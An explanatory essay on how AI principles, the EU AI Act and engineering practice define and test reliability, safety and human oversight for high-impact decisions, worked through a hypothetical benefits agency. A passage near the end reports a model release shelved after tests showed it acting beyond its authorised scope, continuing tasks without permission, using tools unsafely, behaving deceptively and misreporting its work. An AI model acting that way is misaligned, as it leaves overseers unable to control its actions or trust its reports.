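# Reliability, safety and human oversight of high-impact AI decisions: how principles define them and how they are tested

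## What makes a decision high-impact, and what reliability and safety mean

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which treatment a patient gets, who can borrow and who gets an interview. The system may be a statistical model that scores an application, or a language model that reads a file and drafts an answer. Principles of AI ethics commonly call for such systems to be reliable, safe and overseen by a person. Engineers define these requirements separately, though ordinary speech does not clearly distinguish them, and a system can meet one while badly failing another.

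### High-impact decisions

A high-impact decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This definition follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions of this kind; the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* quotes the wording. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect because it changes what that person can claim from the state. Refusing an online credit application may not change the applicant's legal rights, but *What are automatic decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects*, a guidance page from the European physics laboratory CERN, lists credit refusals and denied jobs among the effects serious enough to need the same protection. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) to US federal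 agencies, also presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for diagnosing or treating patients.

How serious an effect is depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a long questionnaire, for any system that automates or supports an administrative decision. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels, and the tool counts the decision's duration and reversibility towards that level, alongside rights, health and economic interests. An earlier version of the tool's page described the bottom of the scale as "reversible and brief" and the top as "irreversible and perpetual". However, overturning a decision may not undo its effects. If an agency reverses a wrongful refusal after three months, paying the arrears will not restore a tenancy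 the claimant lost in the second month.

The number of people affected also matters, even though it does not make any single refusal worse for the person who receives it. A faulty rule in a software system repeats the same mistake in every similar case until somebody notices, so it can harm more people than one careless clerk. The Canadian guidance therefore suggests more frequent reviews where a system affects many clients.

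A hypothetical benefits agency, used as an example from here on, handles 100,000 claims a year. Its AI system reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The system recommends refusing 10,000 claims, and 200 of those recommendations are wrong because the claimants do qualify. In a real agency, the 200 would probably be the hardest figure to obtain, because someone would have to re-examine refused claims to find it.

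### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function, for a stated period, under stated conditions. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a close equivalent in *Engineering a Safer World* and illustrates the qualifications with a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. A system can fail only relative to a requirement and to assumed operating conditions. Leveson points out that if nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, any behaviour is acceptable and there can be no failure.

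How the benefits agency describes its system's function affects what counts as a failure. The agency could say the system is there to apply the written rules to the file as submitted, or to reach the correct entitlement. Suppose a claimant's payslip scans badly and the system recommends refusal for lack of evidence. The system worked under the first description but failed under the second. Choosing the first description might therefore remove some of the 200 wrongful refusals from the agency's statistics without changing anything for the people refused.

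The conditions matter in a similar way. If the agency built its system using claims from employees with one monthly wage, a good record on those claims is weak evidence of how it will handle a claim from a courier who earns from four delivery apps. The agency could fairly say that the courier's claim lies outside the system's operating range, which is the set of inputs, users and circumstances for which its performance is claimed. But the courier gets a decision whether or not the claim is within that range. If the agency mentions the range only after the refusal, that is much less fair, because any failure could then be explained away like the late braking.

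The definition includes a period because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of claims handled. The agency's system wrongly refuses 200 people in 100,000 claims, or 0.2%. If each claim carried that risk independently, the chance of getting through *n* claims without a wrongful refusal would be 0.998 to the power *n*: about 82% for 100 claims, 14% for 1,000, and practically zero for 10,000. So the system can make this mistake rarely and still be practically certain to make it within a year. The independence assumption is generous, because wrongful refusals that come from one misread rule will arrive in clusters, and a month without any is then little evidence about the next.

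Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI and require evidence for any claim of reliability. They say such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented results, which count only while those conditions stay materially the same. A new model version or a changed data source can therefore make earlier test results out of date. They also argue that an average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures what a system can do, but not how dependably it will perform in service. In their view, a system behaves reliably when it detects that it lacks the grounds for an answer and passes the case to a person. This holds provided that the system's stated function includes doing so.

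The word "reliability" is often used more loosely. Microsoft's *Explore the reliability & safety principle*, a training page for educators, explains it as the ability to recover from problems and always be available to users. These properties are useful, but a benefits system could run all year without interruption and refuse the wrong people throughout, so uptime does not establish reliability in the engineering sense.

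### Safety

Safety means keeping harm within acceptable bounds, including when the system fails. Leveson defines it more strictly as the absence of accidents, which are events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Her examples come mostly from spacecraft, chemical plants and transport, but she deliberately includes financial loss, which matters for decisions about benefits and credit. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US government's voluntary risk framework, adopts an international standard that defines safety in terms of danger to human life, health, property or the environment. That list does not clearly cover a family left without income for six weeks, though most people would say the family had been harmed.

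A reliable system can still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very dependably while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. The plant does what its owners built it to do, and making it more reliable in that sense would release more toxins. The benefits agency's system could cause harm in a similar way if the agency's rules treated a missed appointment as withdrawal of the claim and the system applied them perfectly, including to people who missed the appointment because they were in hospital. Testing the system against its specification would find nothing wrong, because every such refusal meets the specification.

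Leveson goes further in a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements that the code implemented correctly. This is one expert's reading of hundreds of accident reports, mainly about physical machinery, and it includes no rate for decisions about people. It still seems a good reason to examine closely what an agency has told its system to do before measuring how well the system does it.

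A system can also be safe and unreliable. Engineers design some equipment to fail safely by stopping when something goes wrong. Suppose the agency's system halts and hands the claim to a caseworker whenever a record is missing or two records disagree, and this happens with one claim in four. The system is unreliable at producing recommendations, but it may wrongly refuse very few people. Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens to the claimant in the meantime. Someone whose existing payments continue during the check loses little, but a new applicant with no income can lose a great deal while waiting in a queue that the system has made longer.

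This is why it makes little sense to certify software as safe by itself. Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall. Similarly, two agencies might run the same risk-scoring software, but the dangers are very different if one uses the score to decide which claims to read first and the other uses it to stop payments.

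### Two kinds of error, and what an average hides

A system that sorts cases into two groups can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case in which the system reports something that is not there, and a false negative is a case in which it misses something that is. "Positive" means whatever the system is meant to detect. The benefits system checks for grounds to refuse, so a false positive is a refusal recommended for someone who qualifies, and a false negative is a payment recommended for someone who does not. The false positive is the worse error for the claimant. In a cancer scan, the positive finding is a tumour, and the worse error is usually the false negative, a missed tumour.

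The agency's 200 wrongful refusals are false positives. To see how they affect accuracy, suppose also that 800 of the 90,000 recommended payments are wrong (another invented figure).

| | Claimant qualifies | Claimant does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 200 (false positives) | 9,800 |
| System recommends payment | 89,200 | 800 (false negatives) |

The system is right in 99,000 of 100,000 cases, so its accuracy is 99%. It wrongly refuses 200 people and wrongly pays 800. A second system that wrongly refuses 800 and wrongly pays 200 is also 99% accurate, but four times as many people go without money they are owed. Recommending payment for everybody would be right in 89.4% of cases and would wrongly refuse no one, so an accuracy figure near 90% would mean little here.

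The 200 wrong refusals can seem like more or fewer depending on the denominator. They are 2% of refusals, about 0.22% of the people who qualify, and 0.2% of all claims. A supplier could honestly quote any of these figures, but the first is the relevant one for someone who has been refused.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 claimants have irregular earnings, and that 150 of the 200 wrongful refusals fall on them. Their rate of wrongful refusal is 3%, nearly sixty times the rate of roughly 0.05% for everyone else, yet overall accuracy is the same as if the errors were spread evenly. NIST says that accuracy measurements "may" break results down by segment of the data. That seems too weak for high-impact decisions, because without the breakdown nobody can tell whether errors are spread evenly or fall almost entirely on one group, such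 as couriers.

An error rate also gives every error the same weight, however much harm it causes. Among the 200, one claimant lives on savings during the appeal, and another stops buying medicine. NIST asks those who measure these systems to consider that some failures cause greater harm, but a percentage can reflect this only if someone first decides which harms are worse and records them separately.

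### A person in the loop, and a person on it

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe a person's place in such a process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing them by the person's causal role. A person is *in the loop* if no decision can be made without their contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the system makes decisions by default and the person can step in to stop or change them. If the person is absent, decisions wait in the first arrangement but still go out in the second.

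At the benefits agency, a caseworker who must sign each of the 10,000 refusals before the letter is sent is in the loop and, at least formally, decides each case. If the letters go out overnight unless a supervisor watching a screen holds one back, the supervisor is on the loop. A supervisor's weekly review can still stop a wrong refusal if the letters wait for it, but a review of last month's log can only improve later decisions. Either person is an overseer if their job is to detect and correct the system's errors, and at a small agency one employee may well do both jobs.

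Neither phrase describes how well the person does the job. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, but they add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make the position effective. Ten thousand refusals over 250 working days is 40 a day. One caseworker working seven and a half hours would have about eleven minutes for each, if they did nothing else. A caseworker who approves all 40 in a morning has the same position in the process as one who reopens every file. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

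US guidance on federal hiring now uses this difference to classify decisions. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), director of the government's personnel office, tells agencies to ask what actually provides the justification for a decision. If officials approve the system's output without reviewing the underlying record, the use remains high-impact even though they signed off on it. If an official reviews the record independently and reasons from it, the memo generally treats the use as outside the category, and the special safeguards for high-impact AI no longer apply. The test is sensible, but it makes the classification depend on how officials review files in everyday practice, and the agency that wants the exemption is also the one that documents their review.

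## What the principles and laws ask for

Many of the AI principles that people still cite date from 2019, when the OECD, an EU expert group and the Australian government each published a set. The sets overlap heavily, and compliance with them is voluntary. Under all three, AI should work properly, avoid unreasonable harm and stay under human control. The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, but the main duties for systems that help decide about benefits, credit or jobs start only in December 2027.

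### How the principles define the terms

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), produced by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. Under Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, a system should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The word "reliable" does not appear in the principle. The OECD's commentary page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. It leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to existing law, such as consumer protection law, and governments must settle how far that law applies to AI.

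In May 2024 the OECD revised the Recommendation. Principle 1.4 now also calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD also moved risk management and traceability into its principle on accountability. Traceability means keeping records that allow someone to investigate an output later.

Stopping a system is different from correcting one of its decisions. The benefits agency could probably satisfy the new clause with an off switch, even if no caseworker could reverse a single refusal. Someone would also have to notice the undesired behaviour before using the switch, and a manager could easily miss 200 wrongful refusals among 9,800 correct ones. Principle 1.2 mentions more everyday oversight, but only as an example of a safeguard, and organisations should apply safeguards in a way "appropriate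 to the context".

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group, give more engineering detail. One of their seven requirements is technical robustness and safety. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, quotes the group's definition, under which developers should take a preventive approach to risk so that systems "reliably behave as intended" and cause as little unexpected harm as possible. This should also hold when a system's surroundings change or when people or other machines try to disrupt it.

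The experts divided the requirement into four parts. The first is security, including resilience to attack. The second is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as asking a human operator before continuing. The third is accuracy, and when a system cannot avoid errors, the experts wanted it to indicate how likely they are. The fourth is reliability and reproducibility. A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

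A reproducible system can still be wrong every time, as when the benefits system misreads the same scanned payslip in ten runs out of ten. Reproducibility still helps the claimant a little, because a caseworker who reruns the claim during an appeal will see the same mistake. If the result changed from run to run, the second run might be correct and the agency might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

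The expert group treated human oversight as a separate requirement and described three approaches to it: a person in the loop, on the loop or "in command". A person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. The group thought this was often impossible or undesirable, so its guidelines don't require a caseworker to sign each refusal. A person in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

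The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) state that a system should operate reliably in accordance with its intended purpose throughout its lifecycle, and that organisations should test and monitor it to check that it does. Organisations should also make it "reliable, accurate and reproducible as appropriate" and match their safety measures to the size of the risk. A system can meet its intended purpose and still have bad requirements, such as the benefits agency's rule on missed appointments. Another of the eight principles partly addresses this by asking organisations to identify and justify their systems' objectives, which would require the agency to defend the rule itself.

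Companies have written principles too. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* presents reliability and safety as a question about how a system might work well for people across different conditions, "including ones that it wasn’t originally intended for". This goes further than the Australian wording and is harder to satisfy. The designers of a benefits tool should consider that caseworkers might well start using it on housing claims. But nobody can test a system in every unplanned context, so no supplier could prove that it had met this goal if a buyer took it literally. Microsoft sets out its detailed requirements separately, in its Responsible AI Standard.

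NIST's voluntary framework comes closest to the engineer's definition of reliability, because it borrows from an international standard that also refers to a given time and given conditions. NIST also expects people to be able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. It has separate principles for "safety and security" and for "human oversight and determination", but none of its ten headings includes the word "reliability".

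The table compares five of these texts on six points. It covers only the principles and their immediate explanations, so a "no" means the point is absent there, though the same body may address it elsewhere.

| | Intended purpose | Unexpected conditions | Reproducibility | Fallback | Monitoring | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (revised 2024) | Only as a warning about uses outside it | Yes | No | Safe retirement only | Through ongoing risk management | Yes |
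| European Commission expert group (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under oversight | Yes, under oversight |
| Australian Government (2019) | Yes | Only under security | Yes, "as appropriate" | No | Yes | Oversight, with no mention of override |
| Microsoft | Yes, and uses beyond it | Yes | No | No | No | People should be "in control" |
| NIST (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five texts refer in some way to human control, but only two clearly call for a fallback. If a claimant's payslip is unreadable, for example, a supplier's system could refuse the claim for lack of evidence or pass it to a caseworker, and either would comply with the Australian reliability principle.

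### What becomes law in the EU

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Articles 9 and 15 cover most of what the principles call safety and reliability.

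Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose.

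Setting thresholds beforehand is probably the most useful of these duties, because it stops a provider from testing first and then declaring the result acceptable. But the provider still chooses the metric. Suppose the supplier of the benefits system decides that it may wrongly refuse no more than 1% of people who qualify. The system passes, because it wrongly refuses about 0.22% of them. If the supplier had instead required that no more than 1% of refusals be wrong, the same system would fail, because 2% of its refusals are wrong. Both thresholds sound strict, and the supplier could argue that either suits the system's purpose, but it has an obvious reason to prefer the one its system passes.

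Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which it may use backup and fail-safe plans. Articles 14 and 15 together address every column of the table, although a fallback plan is optional.

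The duty to declare accuracy should help buyers, who may now get only the figures a supplier chooses to advertise. It will help less if every supplier reports a different measure, so Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage shared benchmarks and measurement methods.

None of this applies yet to the systems in Annex III. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper about liability for human oversight, the omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, so software that helps a doctor choose a treatment will often fall under the later date.

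The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were late. Articles 9 and 15 set goals, and European standards are meant to specify how providers can reach them. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has listed it, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the matching duty. This gives the people who write standards considerable influence over what "appropriate" will mean in practice.

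In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on subjects including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they announced a faster procedure that lets a draft skip the usual final vote if it passes public consultation, and they aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The draft that went to consultation that month was about quality management, which concerns how a provider organises and documents its work, and a provider could do this very well while its system wrongly refuses far too many people.

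If CEN and CENELEC keep to that schedule, suppliers of benefits, credit and hiring systems will have about a year to apply the standards before the duties begin. That is little time for a supplier that has never recorded the data it needs to estimate its error rate.

### What the texts leave open

These texts alone are not enough to judge the benefits agency's system, because none of them settles what counts as a failure. The OECD's phrase "undesired behaviour" leaves open who has to find the behaviour undesirable. A finance department under pressure to cut spending may worry about the 800 wrong payments and hardly notice the 200 wrong refusals, while a claimants' charity would do the opposite. The two groups would report different numbers of failures for the same system behaviour.

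The principles and laws also don't specify an acceptable rate. The OECD rules out "unreasonable" risk, measures should be proportionate under the Australian principles, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. These requirements are sensible, but an agency can't use them to determine whether a rate of 2% is acceptable. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires the provider to record a number.

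A less obvious gap is that the AI Act lets the provider set the operating range. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions described in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could therefore exclude people with irregular earnings, such as the courier, and still keep all its commitments, even if the agency ran their claims through the system. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility* advises developers to document the assumptions and conditions under which they expect a system to work. This is good advice, but the documentation will protect the courier only if someone at the agency compares it with the people who actually apply.

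The organisation that built or uses an AI system usually checks it. In 2020 the EU expert group published a self-assessment checklist for its guidelines, after trying out a draft with organisations. The AI Act is legally binding, but for most uses in Annex III, including benefits, credit and hiring, it lets providers assess their own compliance before sale. Public authorities can investigate afterwards. Self-assessment is cheaper and the supplier knows the system best, but a supplier that has misunderstood benefits law will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

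*Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC) wrote to update the 2019 principles, tells organisations to assign and document who is accountable for testing AI systems and for human oversight of each one. These people should have defined skills, authority and enough resources. Where several companies contribute to a system, the guidance asks them to agree who will monitor performance and who will deal with faults. This could prevent the common situation in which the agency blames the supplier's model and the supplier blames the agency's data. However, the guidance does not require the people who check a system to be independent of those who want it to succeed. The 2019 principles went further for systems with a significant impact on individual rights, which they said should be accountable to external review.

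### Whether vague principles are worth having

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known criticism of AI principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that their resemblance to the principles of medical ethics is misleading because medicine doesn't rely on principles alone. Doctors owe duties to their patients, belong to a profession with a long history of shared norms, use tested methods for putting principles into practice, and can lose their licence. AI developers mostly lack these things. They may also have to serve an employer whose interests conflict with those of the people their systems affect. Developers who all endorse "reliability" may still disagree deeply about what it requires.

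Some evidence from Australia fits this criticism. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), an interview study of researchers and engineers at the national science agency, starts from the premise that published principles were converging but a gap remained between them and techniques designers could readily adopt. NAIC cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with ethical statements about AI performance, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. The survey can't show why. Some organisations may have lacked money or staff, and NAIC notes that smaller ones struggle with the more expensive practices. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat an organisation's endorsement of a principle as evidence about its systems.

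Defenders of general wording can reply that a principle has to cover very different systems. The OECD says it wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. Leslie (2019), in a guide for the British public sector titled *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, points out that a spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than a system that detects cancer in blood samples, and argues that governance should be proportionate. A single error rate would not suit both, because one mistake in a hundred cases would be a nuisance in an inbox but might be unacceptable in a cancer test. On this view, the principle states the aim and more specific documents set the numbers for each sector.

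This reply is fair, but it works only if the more specific documents contain the numbers, and those for practitioners so far mostly cover procedure. The Australian Government's *5. Reliability and safety*, part of an assessment framework for public bodies, turns the 2019 principle into seven questions. Officials must say whether their data suit the task, whether they will run a pilot, and whether they have a monitoring plan and can safely disengage the system. They must also outline any areas of concern in the test results. The benefits agency could answer every question well whether its system wrongly refused 200 people a year or 2,000, because the document sets no level at which a result becomes a concern. PANELFIT's *Checklist* likewise asks whether an organisation has a process for describing when its system fails and a method for measuring reliability.

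These questions are still worth asking because an agency with no monitoring plan will learn about wrongful refusals from appeals, which people who are ill or short of money may never make. But a completed form is evidence that officials considered the problem, and it provides little information about how the system performs.

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about the law in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. They find no measurable criteria for fairness in the Act and warn that the ambiguity exposes companies to legal risk and could discourage investment. They propose combining common industry standards with enforceable rules for high-risk systems. Because they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal and deal with fairness, their criticism does not fully apply to accuracy, for which Article 9 requires thresholds. However, the Act does not say how to judge whether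 an accuracy figure is good enough.

European standards can narrow this gap but probably won't close it. CEN and CENELEC are writing them for every kind of high-risk system, from exam marking to credit scoring, so the spam filter argument applies here too, and one permitted error rate would suit hardly any of these uses. Standards this broad can set out how to choose a metric, run a test and report the uncertainty in the result, but not how many eligible people a benefits agency may wrongly refuse. That limit depends on how long an appeal takes, what claimants live on in the meantime and how often caseworkers make the same mistake without the system.

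Mittelstadt's criticism therefore seems right about the principles but partly out of date about the law. From December 2027, a provider that sets no thresholds or declares no accuracy figures will be breaking the law, whereas ignoring the 2019 guidelines broke no law. His point about professional duties still applies, because the Act does not make a software supplier answerable to a claimant in the way a doctor is to a patient. Until December 2027, a benefits agency that wants a definition of failure, a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and an independent check will usually have to write them into its contract with the supplier.

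## Turning a principle into a claim that can be tested

A benefits agency that accepts the principle of reliability still has to decide what would count as breaking it. Microsoft (2022) published an unusually detailed procedure for this in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its own product teams. Three of the Standard's goals concern reliability and safety. RS1 covers the conditions in which a system should work and the errors it may make, RS2 covers what happens when it fails, and RS3 covers monitoring after release. Each team must write down its own error rate, since none of the goals contains one, and other people can then check it.

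This version is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard with separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' products. Some requirements are core, and others apply only in particular scenarios. The report describes the new Standard's structure, so it is unclear whether RS1 to RS3 remain in their 2022 wording. They are still a good worked example, because an agency could follow the same steps with a system from any supplier.

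### Saying what counts as failure

Under RS1, the team first documents how it defines reliable and safe behaviour. The benefits agency might write that its system fails whenever it recommends refusing a claimant who would qualify if a competent caseworker read the file and asked for anything missing. By this definition, recommending refusal because of the badly scanned payslip is a failure, even if the supplier blames the scan. Testers can check the system against this definition by having caseworkers decide a set of refused claims afresh, without seeing the recommendation, and comparing their decisions with the system's. Caseworkers will sometimes disagree with each other, so the agency should also name someone to settle disputed files.

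Pan and colleagues argue that a definition of failure should cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results. They include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and even correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. For example, suppose the system rightly refuses a claimant, but does so after reading somebody else's bank statement. The letter gives a false reason, and sooner or later the same mix-up will cause the system to refuse someone who qualifies.

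RS2 requires the team to list predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and how each would affect people. For this, Microsoft recommends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in reliability engineering. The team goes through the system part by part and works out how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, whom it would affect, how anyone would notice, and what could prevent it or limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI, with failure modes such as overconfidence, changes in the incoming cases and faulty connections to other software. A short version for the benefits agency might look like this.

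| Failure | Likely cause | Effect on the claimant | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable payslip treated as missing evidence | Poor scan | Refusal despite qualifying | More refusals for "no evidence" | Caseworker reads the original |
| Old rule applied after a change in the law | Outdated reference documents | Wrongful refusal of a whole group | Known test claims give the old answer | Retest before each rule change |
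| Wrong average for irregular earnings | System built on monthly wages | Refusal of couriers and others | Refusal rates differ by type of earnings | Caseworker decides these claims |
| No reply from the wage-record database | Failed connection | Refusal or delay | Error messages in the log | Pause the claim and keep existing payments going |

Engineers often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to rank the rows. The ranking can mislead, because a failure that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets the same total, 40, as one that scores 2, 5 and 4, though the first might cause a family to lose its home and the second might delay a letter. FMEA also starts from the ways a system can break down, so it can easily miss a harmful requirement such as the agency's rule on missed appointments. The team has to look for such harms separately,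 by working out what happens to claimants when everything works correctly.

### Stating the operating range

RS1 also requires the team to identify "operational factors", such as the quality of the input and the setting in which people use the system, and to set an acceptable range for each. The agency's factors might include scan quality, the number of employers and the date of the benefit rules. The agency could then limit its performance claims to legible scans from people with no more than two employers. Microsoft requires teams to check that their training and test data cover these ranges, and to tell customers which uses the system doesn't support.

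Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. Software can measure the resolution of a scan or count the employers on a form, and it can pass the courier's claim to a caseworker before recommending anything. It can't easily detect that a claimant has left a violent partner and no longer has access to the joint bank statements, so a stated range that excludes people in that position would not protect them. The agency should define the range, as far as possible, by facts that the software or a clerk can check. It should also test claims near the edges of the range, including some that testers have deliberately made difficult.

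### Setting an acceptable rate for each error

Under RS1, the team sets an acceptable error rate for the system overall and another for operation within the stated ranges. It also considers whether some uses need lower rates, including separate rates for false positives and false negatives. The agency needs one limit for wrongful refusals and another for wrong payments.

Severity should influence both limits. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

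risk ≈ probability of a violation × expected severity when a violation occurs

Suppose the agency treats a wrongful refusal as the violation and measures its severity in weeks without income. Of the 200 people it wrongly refuses in a year, 190 lose four weeks of income and ten lose forty, an average of 5.8 weeks. Multiplying this average by the 0.2% chance of a wrongful refusal gives a risk of 0.0116 weeks per claim, or 1,160 weeks over 100,000 claims. The ten worst-hit people account for 5% of the errors and about a third of the lost weeks.

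The formula treats forty weeks lost by one person as equal to four weeks lost by each of ten people, which someone facing eviction would probably dispute. It also relies on an average that is hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues note that when AI systems carry out tasks by themselves, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Errors about benefits may well be similar. If the agency investigated 20 of its 200 errors at random, it would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the ten worst. In that case, it would estimate the average loss at four weeks.

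Another way to set a limit is to work out when checking stops being worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks AI drafts for errors. In this model, checking pays only if the share of wrong drafts is above

*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* is the time to repair it, and *c* is the time it costs somebody if it gets through. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes on average to find a wrongful refusal and thirty to put it right. If the agency counts only the five hours its own staff would spend on an appeal, the threshold is 10/270, or 3.7%. As 2% of the system's refusals are wrong, checking them would seem to waste time. If the agency adds 45 hours for the claimant's losses, the threshold falls to 10/2,970, or about 0.3%, and checking is clearly worthwhile. Hours are a poor measure of going without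 food, and the model is a simple one, but the acceptable rate changes elevenfold depending on whose losses the agency includes.

Older safety fields permit lower failure rates for more severe failures. Guidance for certifying large passenger aircraft in the US and Europe limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours, "hazardous" failures to about one per ten million, and "major" failures to about one per 100,000. The industrial standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as emergency shut-off valves, partly by how often they may fail when needed. The limit is between one in ten and one in 100 at the lowest grade, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at the highest.

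The agency's system recommends a wrongful refusal about once every nine working hours. The aviation figure is a poor comparison because a plane crash is much more serious than a wrongful refusal. The industrial figures are a closer match because they count failures per use. Their lowest grade is lenient enough that a valve that fails one time in twenty can be acceptable if other protections are in place. The agency could similarly argue that a 2% error rate among refusals is acceptable because caseworkers will catch the mistakes, but only if it has measured how many they catch.

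The grading is probably the most useful thing to borrow. The agency might allow one wrong refusal in 1,000 for a small supplement and one in 10,000 where the payment is a claimant's only income. Its present system, with 20 wrong refusals in every 1,000, would exceed both limits.

### Writing release criteria

A release criterion uses a limit to decide whether the system goes into service. The agency's might read: "Independent caseworkers will re-decide 3,000 refusals, drawn at random from recent claims within the operating range. The system will go into service only if they find none wrong." The EU's AI Act will require providers to set thresholds in advance, and the agency should also set in advance how many cases to test, how to choose them and what happens if the system fails.

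The weak point of Microsoft's 2022 text is that a system can fail its test and still be released, with narrower uses or revised criteria. If a system can't meet its criteria, RS1 requires the team to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation. For some sensitive uses with extra quality requirements, the company's Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed, and the team documents any changes to the criteria.

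Narrowing the uses may be the right response. The agency might eliminate 150 of the 200 wrongful refusals by withdrawing the system from claims with irregular earnings, although roughly five in every 1,000 of the remaining refusals would still be wrong. Lowering the pass mark is harder to defend, because it doesn't reduce claimants' losses. A contract could name who may change a criterion and require them to publish their reasons.

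Safety criteria sometimes stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests it continued a task without asking permission, or used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

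The model had, however, become less prone to what Jain described as "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. A single average over all the tests could have let this gain offset the failures, so OpenAI seems to have judged scope and honesty separately. Judging them separately would also help a benefits agency, because a system that works persistently through difficult files would still badly mislead the caseworker reviewing its recommendation if it claimed to have checked a wage record it never opened.

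The case is weaker evidence about how well release criteria work in general. OpenAI set the criteria, ran the tests and made the decision. The press reports give no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether a slightly better one would have passed.

### Planning the fallback and the rollback

RS2 requires the team to design out each predictable failure that is likely to harm someone. Where that is impossible, the team must build a fallback and estimate how long it takes to start and use. The agency's fallback for an unreadable payslip is a caseworker. Transferring the file takes a second, but if the file then waits three weeks in a queue, the agency should record three weeks.

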